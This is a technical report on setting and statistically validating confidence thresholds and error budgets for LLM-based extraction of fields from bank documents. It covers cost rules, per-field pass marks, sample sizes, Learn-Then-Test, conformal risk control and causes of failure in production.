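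Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives another version of the threshold by assuming that every reviewed field has the same remaining probability of error, r_H, however reliable it was before the review. The bank should then accept a field if p ≥ 1 − r_H − c/L. For the account number, r_H = 0.001 gives a threshold of 0.9989, compared with 0.999875 if reviewers catch 80% of errors.

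Lonkar's version suits reviewers who retype every value, because their typing mistakes don't depend on how well the LLM read the page. The other version suits reviewers who compare the displayed value with the page and change it only if it looks wrong. The difference matters most for fields where errors are expensive. If reviewers introduce an error into one in every 1,000 correct account numbers, sending them account numbers that are already 99.95% correct will add more errors than it removes.

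### Setting the rule on measured accuracy

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an output is correct, and a bank has only an estimate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against applying the rule directly to estimated scores. Suppose fields scored 0.99 are correct only 97% of the time. A bank that set its threshold at 0.99 would accept an expected loss of $1.50 on each of those fields to avoid a $0.50 review.

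If a bank needs 99% accuracy, it should use its calibration set to find the score at which 99% of outputs are correct. If outputs scored around 0.95 reach that accuracy, the threshold should be 0.95. The bank has to check outputs scored near the threshold, because the average accuracy of all outputs above it will usually be higher.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that Chow's rule requires only knowing whether the true probability is above or below the threshold, so the score doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. If the threshold is 0.8, the rule accepts an output whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A bank with few labelled examples can therefore concentrate them around the likely threshold.

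Errors in the estimated probabilities also weaken the case for a single threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that using a separate threshold for each class of data gave a better balance of errors and rejections than Chow's rule when the probabilities were inexact. The test used remote-sensing images, but the same reasoning applies to documents. If high scores overstate accuracy for free text but not for numbers, as Kumar found, one threshold will be too low for the text or too high for the numbers.

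### How an error budget differs from the cost rule

The cost rule limits the risk of error of each output the gate accepts, whereas an error budget limits the average risk across all accepted outputs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best policy under either is a threshold on each output's risk of error. But a threshold that accepts as many outputs as the budget allows can let through some whose risk exceeds the budget, because very safe outputs bring the average down.

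Suppose the 6,000 fields that the gate accepts in the loan example fall into two groups. Each review costs $0.50 and finds every error, and each undetected error costs $50.

| | Fields | Share correct | Errors | Cost of accepting | Cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fields | 5,000 | 99.9% | 5 | $250 | $2,500 |
| Doubtful fields | 1,000 | 97.5% | 25 | $1,250 | $500 |
| All accepted fields | 6,000 | 99.5% | 30 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

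The 1,000 doubtful fields fail the cost rule because fewer than 99% of them are correct, even though the batch as a whole is well within the 1% error budget and is cheaper to accept than to review in full. Reviewing only those fields cuts the batch's daily cost from $1,500 to $750. It also lowers coverage from 60% to 50% and the accepted error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. Even if reviewers catch only 80% of the errors, the bank still saves $500 a day.

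A strict budget can have the opposite effect. Suppose the budget is 0.1% and the bank has 1,000 fields that are each 99.5% correct. Accepting them would cost $250 and reviewing them $500, so the cost rule favours accepting them, but that may exceed the budget. If the bank reviews them to stay within the budget, it acts as if an error cost at least $100. That is sensible if the $50 estimate leaves out harm to customers; otherwise, the budget is probably too strict.

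Franc and colleagues note that the cost approach is hard to use when the cost of an error and the cost of rejection are in different units. A bank has this problem when it compares minutes of staff time with the harm of a wrongly refused mortgage. With an error budget, the bank doesn't have to put a price on the harm, but it still has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Using both makes sense, with the budget as a ceiling on the average and the cost rule as a check on the weakest accepted outputs.

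Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much review a 1% error budget required on six financial document tasks, including extracting fund terms and reconciling balances. When the LLMs gave no confidence score, people had to check everything. When the LLMs cited their sources and stated their confidence, people had to check 49% of the output. Ahuja set each threshold on half the cases and applied it to the other half, where the error rate stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. Choosing the thresholds with hindsight would have lowered the estimated share needing review to 40%. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a bank should probably plan to check more than 49%.

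### Consequence, reversibility and volume

A bank should set a separate threshold for each field because the cost of an error varies so much between fields. The figures below are invented and assume each review costs $0.50.

| Field | Cost of an error | Threshold, perfect review | Threshold, 80% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street name, used only for statistics | $0.40 | Accept all | Accept all |
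| Employer's name | $10 | 0.95 | 0.9375 |
| Contract date | $50 | 0.99 | 0.9875 |
| Account number, payment usually recoverable | $600 | 0.9992 | 0.9990 |
| Account number, payment not recoverable | $5,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999875 |

The two account-number examples differ only in whether the payment can be reversed. If the bank recovers nine out of ten misdirected $5,000 payments and spends $100 handling each case, an error costs $600 on average. A short delay before payment, with a check of the recipient's name, could therefore justify a lower threshold. It may also be more practical than a threshold of 0.9999, because showing that a gate is that accurate takes tens of thousands of labelled examples.

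The estimated loss from an error should include what customers lose. A wrongly refused loan may cost the bank a few hundred dollars in profit, while the applicant may lose a house. If the bank counts only its own loss, its threshold will be too low. Lonkar recommends that business, control and risk staff estimate the losses together, express them in money only where evidence supports the estimate, and otherwise rank errors by severity.

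Volume affects a percentage budget but has no direct effect on the cost rule, since ten times as many fields bring ten times the review costs and ten times the errors. If a gate accepts 125,000 account numbers a year, a budget of 0.1% allows 125 wrong ones. A bank that will tolerate only five needs a budget of 0.004%, and must halve it if volume doubles. High volume also lets one fault do a lot of damage before anyone notices. If the LLM misreads a large employer's new payslip format, it may misread hundreds of payslips in a morning. A daily cap on how many documents the gate accepts from any new template would limit the loss.

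US supervisors have set error limits for individual data fields before, though not for AI. The FFIEC, a council of financial supervisors, told examiners in its *HMDA Examiner Transaction Testing Guidelines* (2017) how to check the mortgage data that lenders collected from January 2018 onwards. For a lender with more than 100,000 entries, the full sample was 159 files. Four errors in any one field, or 2.5% of the sample, meant the lender had to correct that field throughout its data and resubmit the data. Inside Mortgage Finance reports in *FFIEC Issues HMDA Examiner Transaction Testing Guidelines* that the guidelines dropped an older limit on the number of files with at least one error.

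The FFIEC also defined what counted as an error in each field. Examiners ignored differences of up to three days in an application date and up to $1,000 in a loan amount. These tolerances may be fine for studying mortgage lending, but a $1,000 difference in a payment is a serious error. Examiners could order corrections even below the 2.5% limit if the errors were likely to distort the analysis, such as when a lender had recorded many withdrawn applications as refusals. A bank could add a similar exception to its own error limits, so that a repeated error triggers action even when the total is within the limit.

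### From fields to documents

A low error rate per field can become a high error rate per document. If a document has 20 fields with independent errors, and each field is 99.5% likely to be correct, then all 20 are correct with probability 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%. About 9.5% of such documents therefore contain at least one error. To bring that down to 1%, each field would have to be about 99.95% likely to be correct.

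Errors are rarely independent, so the true share of documents with errors depends on how the errors cluster. A thousand such documents contain about 100 wrong fields. If no document has more than one, 100 documents are affected, but if the errors all fall on a few unreadable scans, the number could be as low as five. A bank should count the affected documents in its tests instead of relying on the formula.

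A confidence score averaged over a whole document can stay high even when the most important field is unreadable. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a gate that averaged confidence over all the characters on a medical prescription, so a garbled line containing a drug name hardly changed the score. With a threshold of 0.87, the gate accepted 73% of 49 images, but the drug name was unreadable in 42% of those it accepted. Requiring the software to find at least one prescription line would have cut this to 21%. That improvement is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers devised the check after seeing the images. But the flaw in averaging is clear enough, and it would affect an account number in a long loan agreement in the same way.

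Alternatively, a pipeline can hold back a whole output if any part of it is doubtful. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model to automatically transcribe* (2021) describes this approach for 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes. Each code had three digits, and the researchers sent an image to a person if any digit scored below 0.65. This suited the task because one wrong digit makes the whole code wrong.

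For bank documents, one doubtful field should hold back the whole document in these cases:

- The next step uses the fields together. A payment needs the right amount, currency and account number, so two correct values are no use without the third.
- A check shows that something is wrong but not where. If net pay plus deductions doesn't equal gross pay, any of the figures could be the wrong one.
- The doubt concerns the document itself, for example whether a page is missing or the payslip belongs to someone else.

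In other cases, the bank can release the remaining fields and review only the doubtful one, so that an uncertain street name doesn't delay an income check. Holding back a document whenever any field is doubtful would also be expensive. If each of 20 fields independently has a 3% chance of falling below its threshold, the bank would hold back 46% of documents. It would hold back 11% if it did so only for doubts about four critical fields.

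Once a reviewer has the page open, checking a second field costs less than checking the first. If $0.40 of the $0.50 cost of checking the first field goes to opening the file and finding the page, each further field costs $0.10 to check, and the threshold for a $50 error rises from 0.99 to 0.998. The software could use this higher threshold to decide which other fields to highlight.

### Separate pass marks for critical fields

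Lonkar's framework sets conditions a system must meet before a bank lets it process anything automatically. It sorts fields into five classes, from cosmetic to critical for safety, compliance or law. The class depends on how the field is used as well as on the field itself. A date might be in the middle class when it is used in a search index but in the highest when it determines a filing deadline.

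A system must reach a minimum overall score and pass a separate test for each critical type of error. Critical errors include wrong amounts, identifiers, signs, currencies and reporting periods, and values attached to the wrong row of a table. The bank sets a maximum error rate for each test in advance and compares it with a cautious upper estimate of the system's error rate, to allow for the limited size of the test.

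Lonkar proves that no weighted average can replace these separate tests, because good results on other fields can always offset poor results on a critical one.

| | Errors in the other 19 fields | Wrong account numbers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 19 | 20 | 99.8% |
| System B | 57 | 1 | 99.7% |

If a wrong account number costs $5,000 and any other error costs $50, System A's errors cost about $101,000 and System B's cost less than $8,000, even though System A has the better average. A maximum error rate of 0.5% for account numbers would exclude System A regardless of its average.

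Some documents also go to a person regardless of their score. The reasons Lonkar lists are failed arithmetic checks, unrecognised currencies, timeouts, and critical fields with no visible evidence on the page. In the last case, the LLM may have guessed the value from context, which Lonkar would count as an error even if the guess were right.

Lonkar reports no experiments on this theoretical framework, and there is no evidence yet that banks using it would make fewer costly mistakes. The argument for separate pass marks is arithmetic and doesn't depend on such evidence. It is less certain that a bank could estimate all the losses and error rates the framework requires.

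### When reviewers are scarce

The cost rule assumes that a bank can buy as many reviews as it wants at the same price, but reviewers take time to hire and train. Chow's 1957 paper considered a version of this problem in which the designer fixes the share of characters to reject and minimises the errors among the rest. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this approach as suitable when nobody can put a precise cost on a rejection but the speed of processing rejected items is the bottleneck.

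In Lonkar's method, the bank chooses the threshold with the lowest total cost of errors and reviews among those that satisfy every pass mark and keep the work within the available share of reviews or reviewer-hours. If no threshold meets all the conditions, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and the bank is not allowed to relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

Suppose each field takes one minute to review and eight reviewers each spend seven hours a day on the queue. They can check 3,360 of the 10,000 daily fields, so the gate has to accept the other 6,640, which is 640 more than in the loan example. If those extra fields are 97% correct, they add about 19 errors and raise the accepted error rate from 0.5% to 0.74%, which still meets a 1% error budget. No threshold can satisfy both a 0.5% budget and the limit on reviewer time, because the gate could accept at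 most 6,000 fields and the reviewers can't check the other 4,000.

The bank could then hire two more reviewers, improve the confidence score, or send fewer documents through the pipeline. Hiring would pay for itself here, because reviewing one of the extra fields costs $0.50 and prevents an expected loss of $1.50. Lowering the threshold whenever the queue gets long would be the worst choice, because queues tend to grow when scans are poor or a new template arrives, which is also when the LLM is likely to make more mistakes.

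### What banks have disclosed

Few public figures exist for the thresholds and error budgets of live bank pipelines. The clearest is still a 1990s target for cheque readers, which required a machine to read half of the cheques with less than 1% error. Jin and colleagues let the operator set the error budget and report tests at 5%, 10% and 20%. At 20%, their gate accepted between 67% and 84% of fields. These budgets are research targets on public documents, not limits that OCBC has disclosed for its own processing.

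A published threshold would be of little use to another bank because it depends on the confidence score it applies to. At a threshold of 0.65, the occupation-code system sent only 2.9% of images to people and had an estimated accuracy of 97%, while at 0.87 the prescription gate let through many unreadable drug names. A bank comparing vendors or peers would learn more from the accepted error rate for each critical field, the coverage at that rate, and the kind of documents tested.

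## How much testing shows that a threshold holds?

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a bank has to check 299 accepted outputs and find no errors. A limit of 0.5% takes 598, a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. The bank has to check more outputs if it finds any errors or if errors cluster within documents. It also has to test the threshold on data that it didn't use to choose the threshold, or use a statistical method that accounts for choosing and testing on the same data.

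### Samples without errors

Suppose the true accepted error rate is η and errors occur independently. Each accepted output then has a 1 − η chance of being right, and the chance that all n outputs in a sample are right is (1 − η)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when η equals the limit:

(1 − η)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − η)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07, which rounds up to 299. Lonkar derives the same formula for critical fields and also gives the quick approximation 3/n. By that rule, 3,000 accepted outputs without an error show that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

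The 95% confidence level means that if a bank tested many gates whose true error rate was exactly 1%, about one in 20 would pass by luck.

Only accepted outputs count towards the sample. At 60% coverage, a bank has to label about 5,000 fields to get 2,995 accepted ones, and about 50,000 to get 29,956. At $0.50 a field, labelling 50,000 would cost about $25,000, which many banks could afford. Finding that many fields may be harder, because a bank that makes 500 loans a month, with one account number each, would need more than eight years to collect them.

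### Samples with a few errors

If the sample contains k errors, the bank needs the chance of seeing k or fewer errors at the limit. The binomial distribution gives it exactly:

P(k or fewer errors) = Σ C(n, i) ηⁱ (1 − η)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. The test succeeds if this probability is at most 5%. The table shows the smallest sample that meets this condition.

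| Errors found | Limit 1% | Limit 0.5% | Limit 0.1% | Limit 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | 947 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,258 | 6,294 | 62,956 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 2,100 | 10,511 | 105,128 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 3,389 | 16,959 | 169,619 |

Allowing one error raises the required sample by almost 60%, from 299 outputs to 473. The bank has to fix the sample size before it starts, because extending a failed test makes an inadequate threshold more likely to pass. For example, a bank might check 299 outputs, find one error, and then check another 174 to reach 473. If the true error rate is 1%, the total chance of passing at either 299 or 473 outputs is 7.6% instead of 5%.

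A test with the smallest sample can also fail a good gate. The gate in the loan example has an accepted error rate of 0.5%, half its 1% budget, but it would usually fail because a sample of 299 outputs would contain no errors only 22% of the time. It would pass 57% of the time with 1,049 outputs and up to five errors allowed, and about 77% of the time with 1,693 outputs and up to ten errors allowed. A bank that expects its gate to be only moderately better than the budget should plan for well over a thousand accepted outputs.

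### Why the data that chose a threshold can't test it

Suppose a vendor tries 20 versions of a prompt, tests each on its own sample of 299 accepted outputs, and keeps any version with no errors. If every version has a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The vendor could honestly report a sample of 299 without an error, but that result would be little evidence of the chosen version's true error rate.

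Banks usually choose the lowest threshold at which the measured error rate is within the budget. This tends to select a point where the sample happened to contain few errors, so the error rate on new data is often higher than the measured rate.

Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by dividing their 10,705 answers into ten parts. They chose each threshold on nine parts and applied it to the tenth. The probe on hidden states met all its accuracy targets on the held-out answers, and its coverage hardly changed. But a text-only logistic regression classifier with a threshold set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

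The size of the accepted group probably explains much of the difference. At the 97% target, the text-only classifier accepted 2.8% of the answers, or about 300. About nine of those were wrong, so a few more or fewer errors could move the threshold a long way. The probe accepted about 4,100, so its threshold depended much less on chance. Held-out testing is therefore most necessary for a strict threshold that accepts few answers, even if the full dataset is large.

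Training the scorer, fitting Platt scaling, comparing prompts and setting the threshold all use up labels. A bank needs separate documents for training, setting the threshold and the final test.

### Learn-Then-Test, step by step

Learn-Then-Test, the procedure behind the OCBC gate, allows for the search for a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. For a confidence gate, the steps are:

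1. Fix the error budget and the confidence level.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration labels.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted outputs and the errors among them. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate equalled the budget.
4. If the p-value is at most 5% (for 95% confidence), the threshold passes. Test the next one on the list, and stop at the first failure.
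5. Use the loosest threshold that passed.

For example, a bank might have a 1% error budget and 4,000 labelled fields, each from a different document.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Measured error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.003 | Pass |
| 0.97 | 1,400 | 4 | 0.29% | 0.002 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% | 0.005 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 2,500 | 16 | 0.64% | 0.037 | Pass |
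| 0.85 | 2,800 | 23 | 0.82% | 0.199 | Fail, so stop |
| 0.80 | 3,500 | 24 | 0.69% | (0.032) | Not tested |

The bank sets the threshold at 0.90, which gives 62.5% coverage. The measured error rate at 0.85 is also below 1%, but 23 errors in 2,800 fields would not be unusual if the true rate were 1%.

The threshold of 0.80 would have passed if the bank had tested it alone. The 700 fields scored between 0.80 and 0.85 contain only one error, perhaps because they come from a clearly printed form that the scorer underrates. But the bank can't ignore the failure at 0.85 after seeing the results. It could give that form its own threshold and test the new design on fresh data.

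The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. The bank can choose a threshold that exceeds the budget only if the first such threshold on its list passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. It therefore doesn't need a stricter p-value cutoff for each extra threshold. If it tested all six thresholds without this rule, a simple correction would divide the 5% by six and require p-values below 0.0083. Only the first three would pass, and coverage would be 50%.

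However, the list shouldn't start with too strict a threshold. If the first threshold accepted only 150 fields, its p-value would be 0.22 even with no errors, and the bank would have to stop with no usable threshold. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) skip thresholds that accept too few outputs to pass even with no errors.

### What the guarantee costs

Brom and Weigang measured the downside of this caution on two models that choose among options described in text: Laya, the judging model that Alves and Vermeersch tested, and Jev, a commercial model. The models had to identify what the user was asking for in each of 2,000 short requests. The researchers drew thousands of simulated calibration sets from these requests and compared Learn-Then-Test with the usual method of taking the lowest threshold that looked accurate enough.

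The table gives four of their results for calibration sets of 1,000 requests. "Missed" is the share of calibration sets that led to a threshold where accuracy was below the target.

| Model and language | Accuracy target | Usual method: missed | Usual method: coverage | Learn-Then-Test: missed | Learn-Then-Test: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95% | 42% | 99% | 3% | 97% |
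| Laya trained on similar requests, Portuguese | 99% | 41% | 95% | 2% | 85% |
| Jev, Portuguese | 99% | 39% | 85% | 1% | 34% |
| Laya without extra training, English | 99% | 53% | 50% | 1% | 6% |

The usual method missed its target about half the time in all four cases. Over the whole study, it missed its target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn-Then-Test did so in none. The guarantee reduced coverage by about two percentage points when the model was already close to the target, but eliminated almost all coverage when a weaker model had to reach 99%. A bank in the latter situation would gain more from a better scorer or more labels than from a less cautious test.

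In the simulations, the calibration sets came from the same requests used to judge the thresholds. When Brom and Weigang tried requests from outside the original set, Learn-Then-Test met its target in four of six cases. A final test on untouched data is therefore still useful. It can also reveal mistakes in applying the method, such as documents that appear in both the training data and the calibration set.

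### How conformal risk control differs

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss for each output, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With n calibration outputs, a largest possible loss of B and a limit of α, the bank takes the loosest threshold that satisfies:

(sum of losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

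The expected loss on the next output is then at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this is an average over possible calibration sets as well as the next output. Suppose nine calibration sets out of ten lead to an error rate of 0.5% and the tenth leads to 5%. The average is 0.95%, which meets a limit of 1%, but a bank with the tenth set would have an error rate five times the limit. Learn-Then-Test at 95% confidence allows the error rate to exceed the limit for at most one calibration set in 20.

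The method also needs a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The error rate among accepted outputs can rise, because a stricter threshold also removes correct outputs from the total. In the worked example, it rises from 0.69% at a threshold of 0.80 to 0.82% at 0.85. The 2022 paper proves that without this condition, the expected loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount up to the maximum.

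A bank could apply conformal risk control to the share of all fields that are both accepted and wrong, because that share can only fall as the threshold rises. With a limit of 0.5% of all fields, the 4,000-field example allows up to 19 errors, so the threshold would be 0.90. But 0.5% of all fields is 0.8% of accepted fields at 62.5% coverage and 5% at 10% coverage, so the bank would also have to set a limit on the accepted error rate.

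Researchers are working on guarantees for losses that can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. One approach replaces each loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but can make the gate very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with smoothing out the rises in the average loss, which is less cautious but applies the limit without the small-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that one extra example would hardly change the result. For a gate with an ordinary error budget, Learn-Then-Test is simpler because it tests the accepted error rate directly.

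A bank should check which method a vendor used, because the names are easy to confuse. Jin and colleagues refer to "conformal risk control" in their abstract, but their gate uses Learn-Then-Test.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average over accepted outputs, so users can't tell from it whether a particular output is correct. Jev gave 819 Portuguese answers a confidence of at least 0.97. Six of them were wrong, and a user couldn't have identified those six from the score.

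An overall test result doesn't show that a threshold holds for groups the bank hasn't tested separately. An error rate of 0.5% across all accepted fields can hide a much higher rate among handwritten ones. To show that handwritten fields meet a 1% limit, the bank needs at least 299 accepted handwritten fields, however many typed ones it has.

Testing several groups can increase the chance of approving a bad gate. If a bank gives five critical fields separate gates and tests each at 95% confidence, the chance of approving at least one bad gate can be almost 25%. Testing each at 99% keeps the total within 5%, but raises the minimum sample for a 0.1% limit from 2,995 to 4,603 per field. The bank doesn't need this correction if it starts automatic processing only when all five fields pass, because any bad field would then have to pass its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

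The guarantee applies only to data like the calibration set. Brom and Weigang calibrated a Jev gate in English for 95% accuracy, and it met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same task. A bank could miss its target in the same way if it calibrated on typed payslips and then accepted photographs of them.

### Errors that cluster within documents

The sample sizes so far assume independent errors. When errors cluster within documents, 20 fields from one page provide less evidence than 20 fields from different pages. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

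design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tested fields per document, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two fields in the same document. The errors are independent if ρ is 0, and the fields in a document are either all right or all wrong if ρ is 1.

With 20 fields per document and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the bank needs 2.9 times as many fields as it would if the fields were independent.

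| Limit | Fields if errors are independent | Fields with a design effect of 2.9 | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 868 | 44 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,735 | 87 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,686 | 435 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 86,873 | 4,344 |

These are approximations, and the bank has to estimate the correlation from earlier errors, since a test without errors provides no information about it. It is simpler to test one randomly chosen field from each document. The bank can also count whole documents. If a random sample of 299 documents contains no wrong accepted fields, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of documents have such an error, however the errors cluster within documents.

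Documents can also be related to each other. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier template as independent can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. For example, a bank might test one field on each of 3,000 payslips, 100 from each of 30 employers. If errors within an employer have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 3,000 fields are worth about 275 independent ones, too few to show even a 1% limit.

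### What an independent validator should receive

The developers should give the validator enough information to repeat the test, because a bare figure such as "99.5% accurate" is of little use.

| The file should contain | The validator should re-run |
|---|---|
| Rules for when an extracted value counts as correct | The rules on close cases, such as swapped dates and missing minus signs |
| Original labels, corrected labels and the estimated label error rate | Labels for a random sample, without seeing the LLM's values |
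| The untouched test documents, the rule for separating them and a record of who had access | A search for duplicates and shared templates, then the whole frozen pipeline |
| Versions of the LLM, prompt, image processing, scorer and threshold | A check that these match what the bank will use |
| Accepted outputs and errors for each field and document type | The error rates, upper limits and p-values |

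Labelling rules can change the result as much as the model does. Alves and Vermeersch marked 81% of the answers in their test correct when they used all the available reference answers, but only 74% when they used one reference per question.

Jin and colleagues publish their matching rules with a version number, so others can check them. Two dates match if they share at least two components, so 21 July 2020 and 22 July 2020 count as the same. The rule for numbers removes brackets, which many financial documents use to show a negative amount, so a payroll debit of (480,000.00) would match a positive 480,000.00. These rules may have made little difference on invoices, but on bank statements they could hide the errors that matter most. A validator would find these problems by reading the rules and trying a few pairs of values.

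Wrong labels can make a good gate fail. If 0.2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect gate would appear to make about six errors in 2,995 accepted fields and would fail a 0.1% limit. An expert can easily fix this by rechecking the six pages.

Labels that hide errors are more dangerous. If the labellers saw the LLM's value first, they may have accepted its mistakes, and the results would not show it. If they missed half of the errors, a measured error rate of 0.1% would mean a true rate of 0.2%. Relabelling a small sample offers limited protection, since finding no wrong labels in 299 fields shows only that the label error rate is below 1%. For critical fields, it is safer to have two people label every value independently and a third settle disagreements, as Lonkar recommends.

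Some disagreements have no right answer because the print is illegible or the document contradicts itself. Lonkar would mark these fields as ambiguous and report how many there are. The validator should check whether the gate accepted them. If the developers removed 100 illegible fields from the test and the gate had accepted 40 of them, the reported error rate is too low.

The developers should split the data by customer, employer or template where possible, so that near-copies of training documents don't appear in the test set. Lonkar suggests testing separately on familiar templates, on unseen templates or institutions, and on documents from a later period. The bank should use the final test set for only one decision. If the gate fails and the developers adjust the threshold in response, those documents become calibration data, and the next test needs new documents.

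The validator needs the number of accepted outputs and errors for each field and document type, since "0% wrong" could mean no errors in 20 fields or in 20,000. The combined error rate also depends on the mix of documents. Suppose a test includes 200 accepted handwritten fields with eight errors and 800 typed ones with two. The combined error rate is 1%. If handwriting makes up only 2% of the fields the threshold accepts in practice, the expected rate is 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.25%, or about 0.33%. The lower figure is the better estimate for the whole workload, but the validator should still object to automatic acceptance of handwritten fields, because 4% of them are wrong.

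## Why can a threshold that passed its tests fail in production?

A test measures how well a threshold works on documents like those in the test and with the same version of the system. In production, the documents, customers or system may change. The LLM may then make more mistakes, so more of them pass the threshold even if the confidence score still ranks right outputs above wrong ones as well as before. The score may also get worse at ranking them. Both happened when researchers applied thresholds to unfamiliar data, and the share of outputs the thresholds could safely accept often fell by more than half.

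### Six causes, with banking examples

A threshold can fail when production documents are harder to read than the test documents. Suppose a bank tests its threshold on payslips scanned by branch staff, then lets customers upload phone photos. The payslips have the same employers and fields, but shadows and folds cause more misread digits. A confidence score that includes image quality will fall for many of these pages, but the LLM's stated confidence may not.

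**New templates** can make a threshold fail. For example, a large employer might change its payroll software, so that net pay appears where gross pay used to be. In the OCBC system, the number of similar past documents had the widest influence on the score, and having few lowered it. Jin and colleagues expect a new template to become familiar after a few occurrences, because the system adds each document to the collection it searches. A person should confirm the field positions before a document is added, or an early mistake could make the wrong position look normal.

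**The mix of customers or languages can change.** Suppose 0.4% of accepted fields are wrong on English payslips and 4% on foreign ones. If foreign payslips supply 2% of accepted fields, the overall error rate is about 0.5%. If the bank starts lending to recent immigrants and that share rises to 20%, the overall rate reaches 1.1% and exceeds a 1% limit, even though the error rate for each kind of payslip hasn't changed.

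**Altered or forged documents.** The score estimates whether the LLM read the page correctly, not whether the page is genuine. If an applicant edits a payslip to show €4,400 instead of €3,400 and the LLM reads €4,400, the score should be high because the reading is correct. A clean digital forgery may score higher than a genuine but crumpled original. The bank needs to check the income against another source, such as the salary payments into the applicant's account.

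A threshold that passed its tests can fail in production if the prompt or model version changes. Even small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy. When Alves and Vermeersch added a field to the output format for the LLM to rate its own answer, accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 60%, compared with 65% without the field. On familiar questions the difference was about one percentage point, so a test on familiar data would have missed most of the problem.

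A threshold can also fail when the correct answer is missing from the prompt's list of options. For example, a bank's prompt might list ten types of document when a customer uploads an eleventh. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, removed the correct option from a list, so that every answer was wrong. Their gate, which used a four-billion-parameter model, still accepted more than half of the answers on average.

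A software fault can have the same effect as a deliberate change. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) describes a run on 13,859 receipt fields that accidentally skipped one of the checks used to compute the score. When Gurram reproduced the fault on intact data, the share of fields the gate could accept with a statistical guarantee fell from 3% to 0.1%. This fault only sent more fields to reviewers, but another could just as easily raise scores.

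**Benchmark questions in the training data.** A vendor might test its product on public invoices that were also in the LLM's training data. The LLM may have memorized some of the answers, which would make its accuracy higher in the test than on the bank's own documents. Alves and Vermeersch warn that both of their main datasets are public and may have been in their LLM's training data, which would affect every score they compared. A bank can avoid this by testing on private documents that the LLM's developer has never had.

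A threshold can also fail because the test was faulty. Gurram fitted a complex score and its threshold on the same receipt fields, allowing at most 10% of accepted fields to be wrong. On other receipts from the same collection, the error rate averaged 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of 40 random splits. When he used separate receipts for the score and the threshold, the average fell to 9.2%. A bank should check for this mistake before attributing a failure to changes in its documents.

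### A test on six unfamiliar datasets

Alves and Vermeersch trained their probe almost entirely on questions about short encyclopedia passages. They then applied it, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, whose sources included biomedical articles, film plots, school exams and science textbooks. The LLM and the grading rules stayed the same.

| Probe on hidden states | Familiar data | Six unfamiliar datasets |
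|---|---|---|
| LLM's answers that were correct | 81% | 65% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accepted answers that were correct (precision), threshold 0.5 | 95% | 88% |
| Correct answers accepted, threshold 0.5 | 76% | 63% |
| Coverage at 10% error budget | 85.5% | 39.1% |
| Coverage at 5% error budget | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Coverage at 3% error budget | 38.2% | 9.0% |

At the old threshold of 0.5, the error rate among accepted answers rose from about 5% on familiar data to 12% on unfamiliar data. The coverage figures are a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose new thresholds using the unfamiliar answers themselves. Even then, with errors limited to 5%, the gate could accept only a third as many answers as on familiar data. With any of the other scores, it could accept no more than 0.4% of answers.

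The gate failed in two different ways that the averages don't show. On DROP, a dataset whose questions often require comparing or counting facts, only 75% of accepted answers were correct, so a bank would have let many errors through. On the textbook questions, 89% of accepted answers were correct, but the gate accepted only 21% of the correct answers, so a bank's main problem would have been an overloaded review queue. On a third dataset, of simple factual relations, the gate worked about as well as on familiar data.

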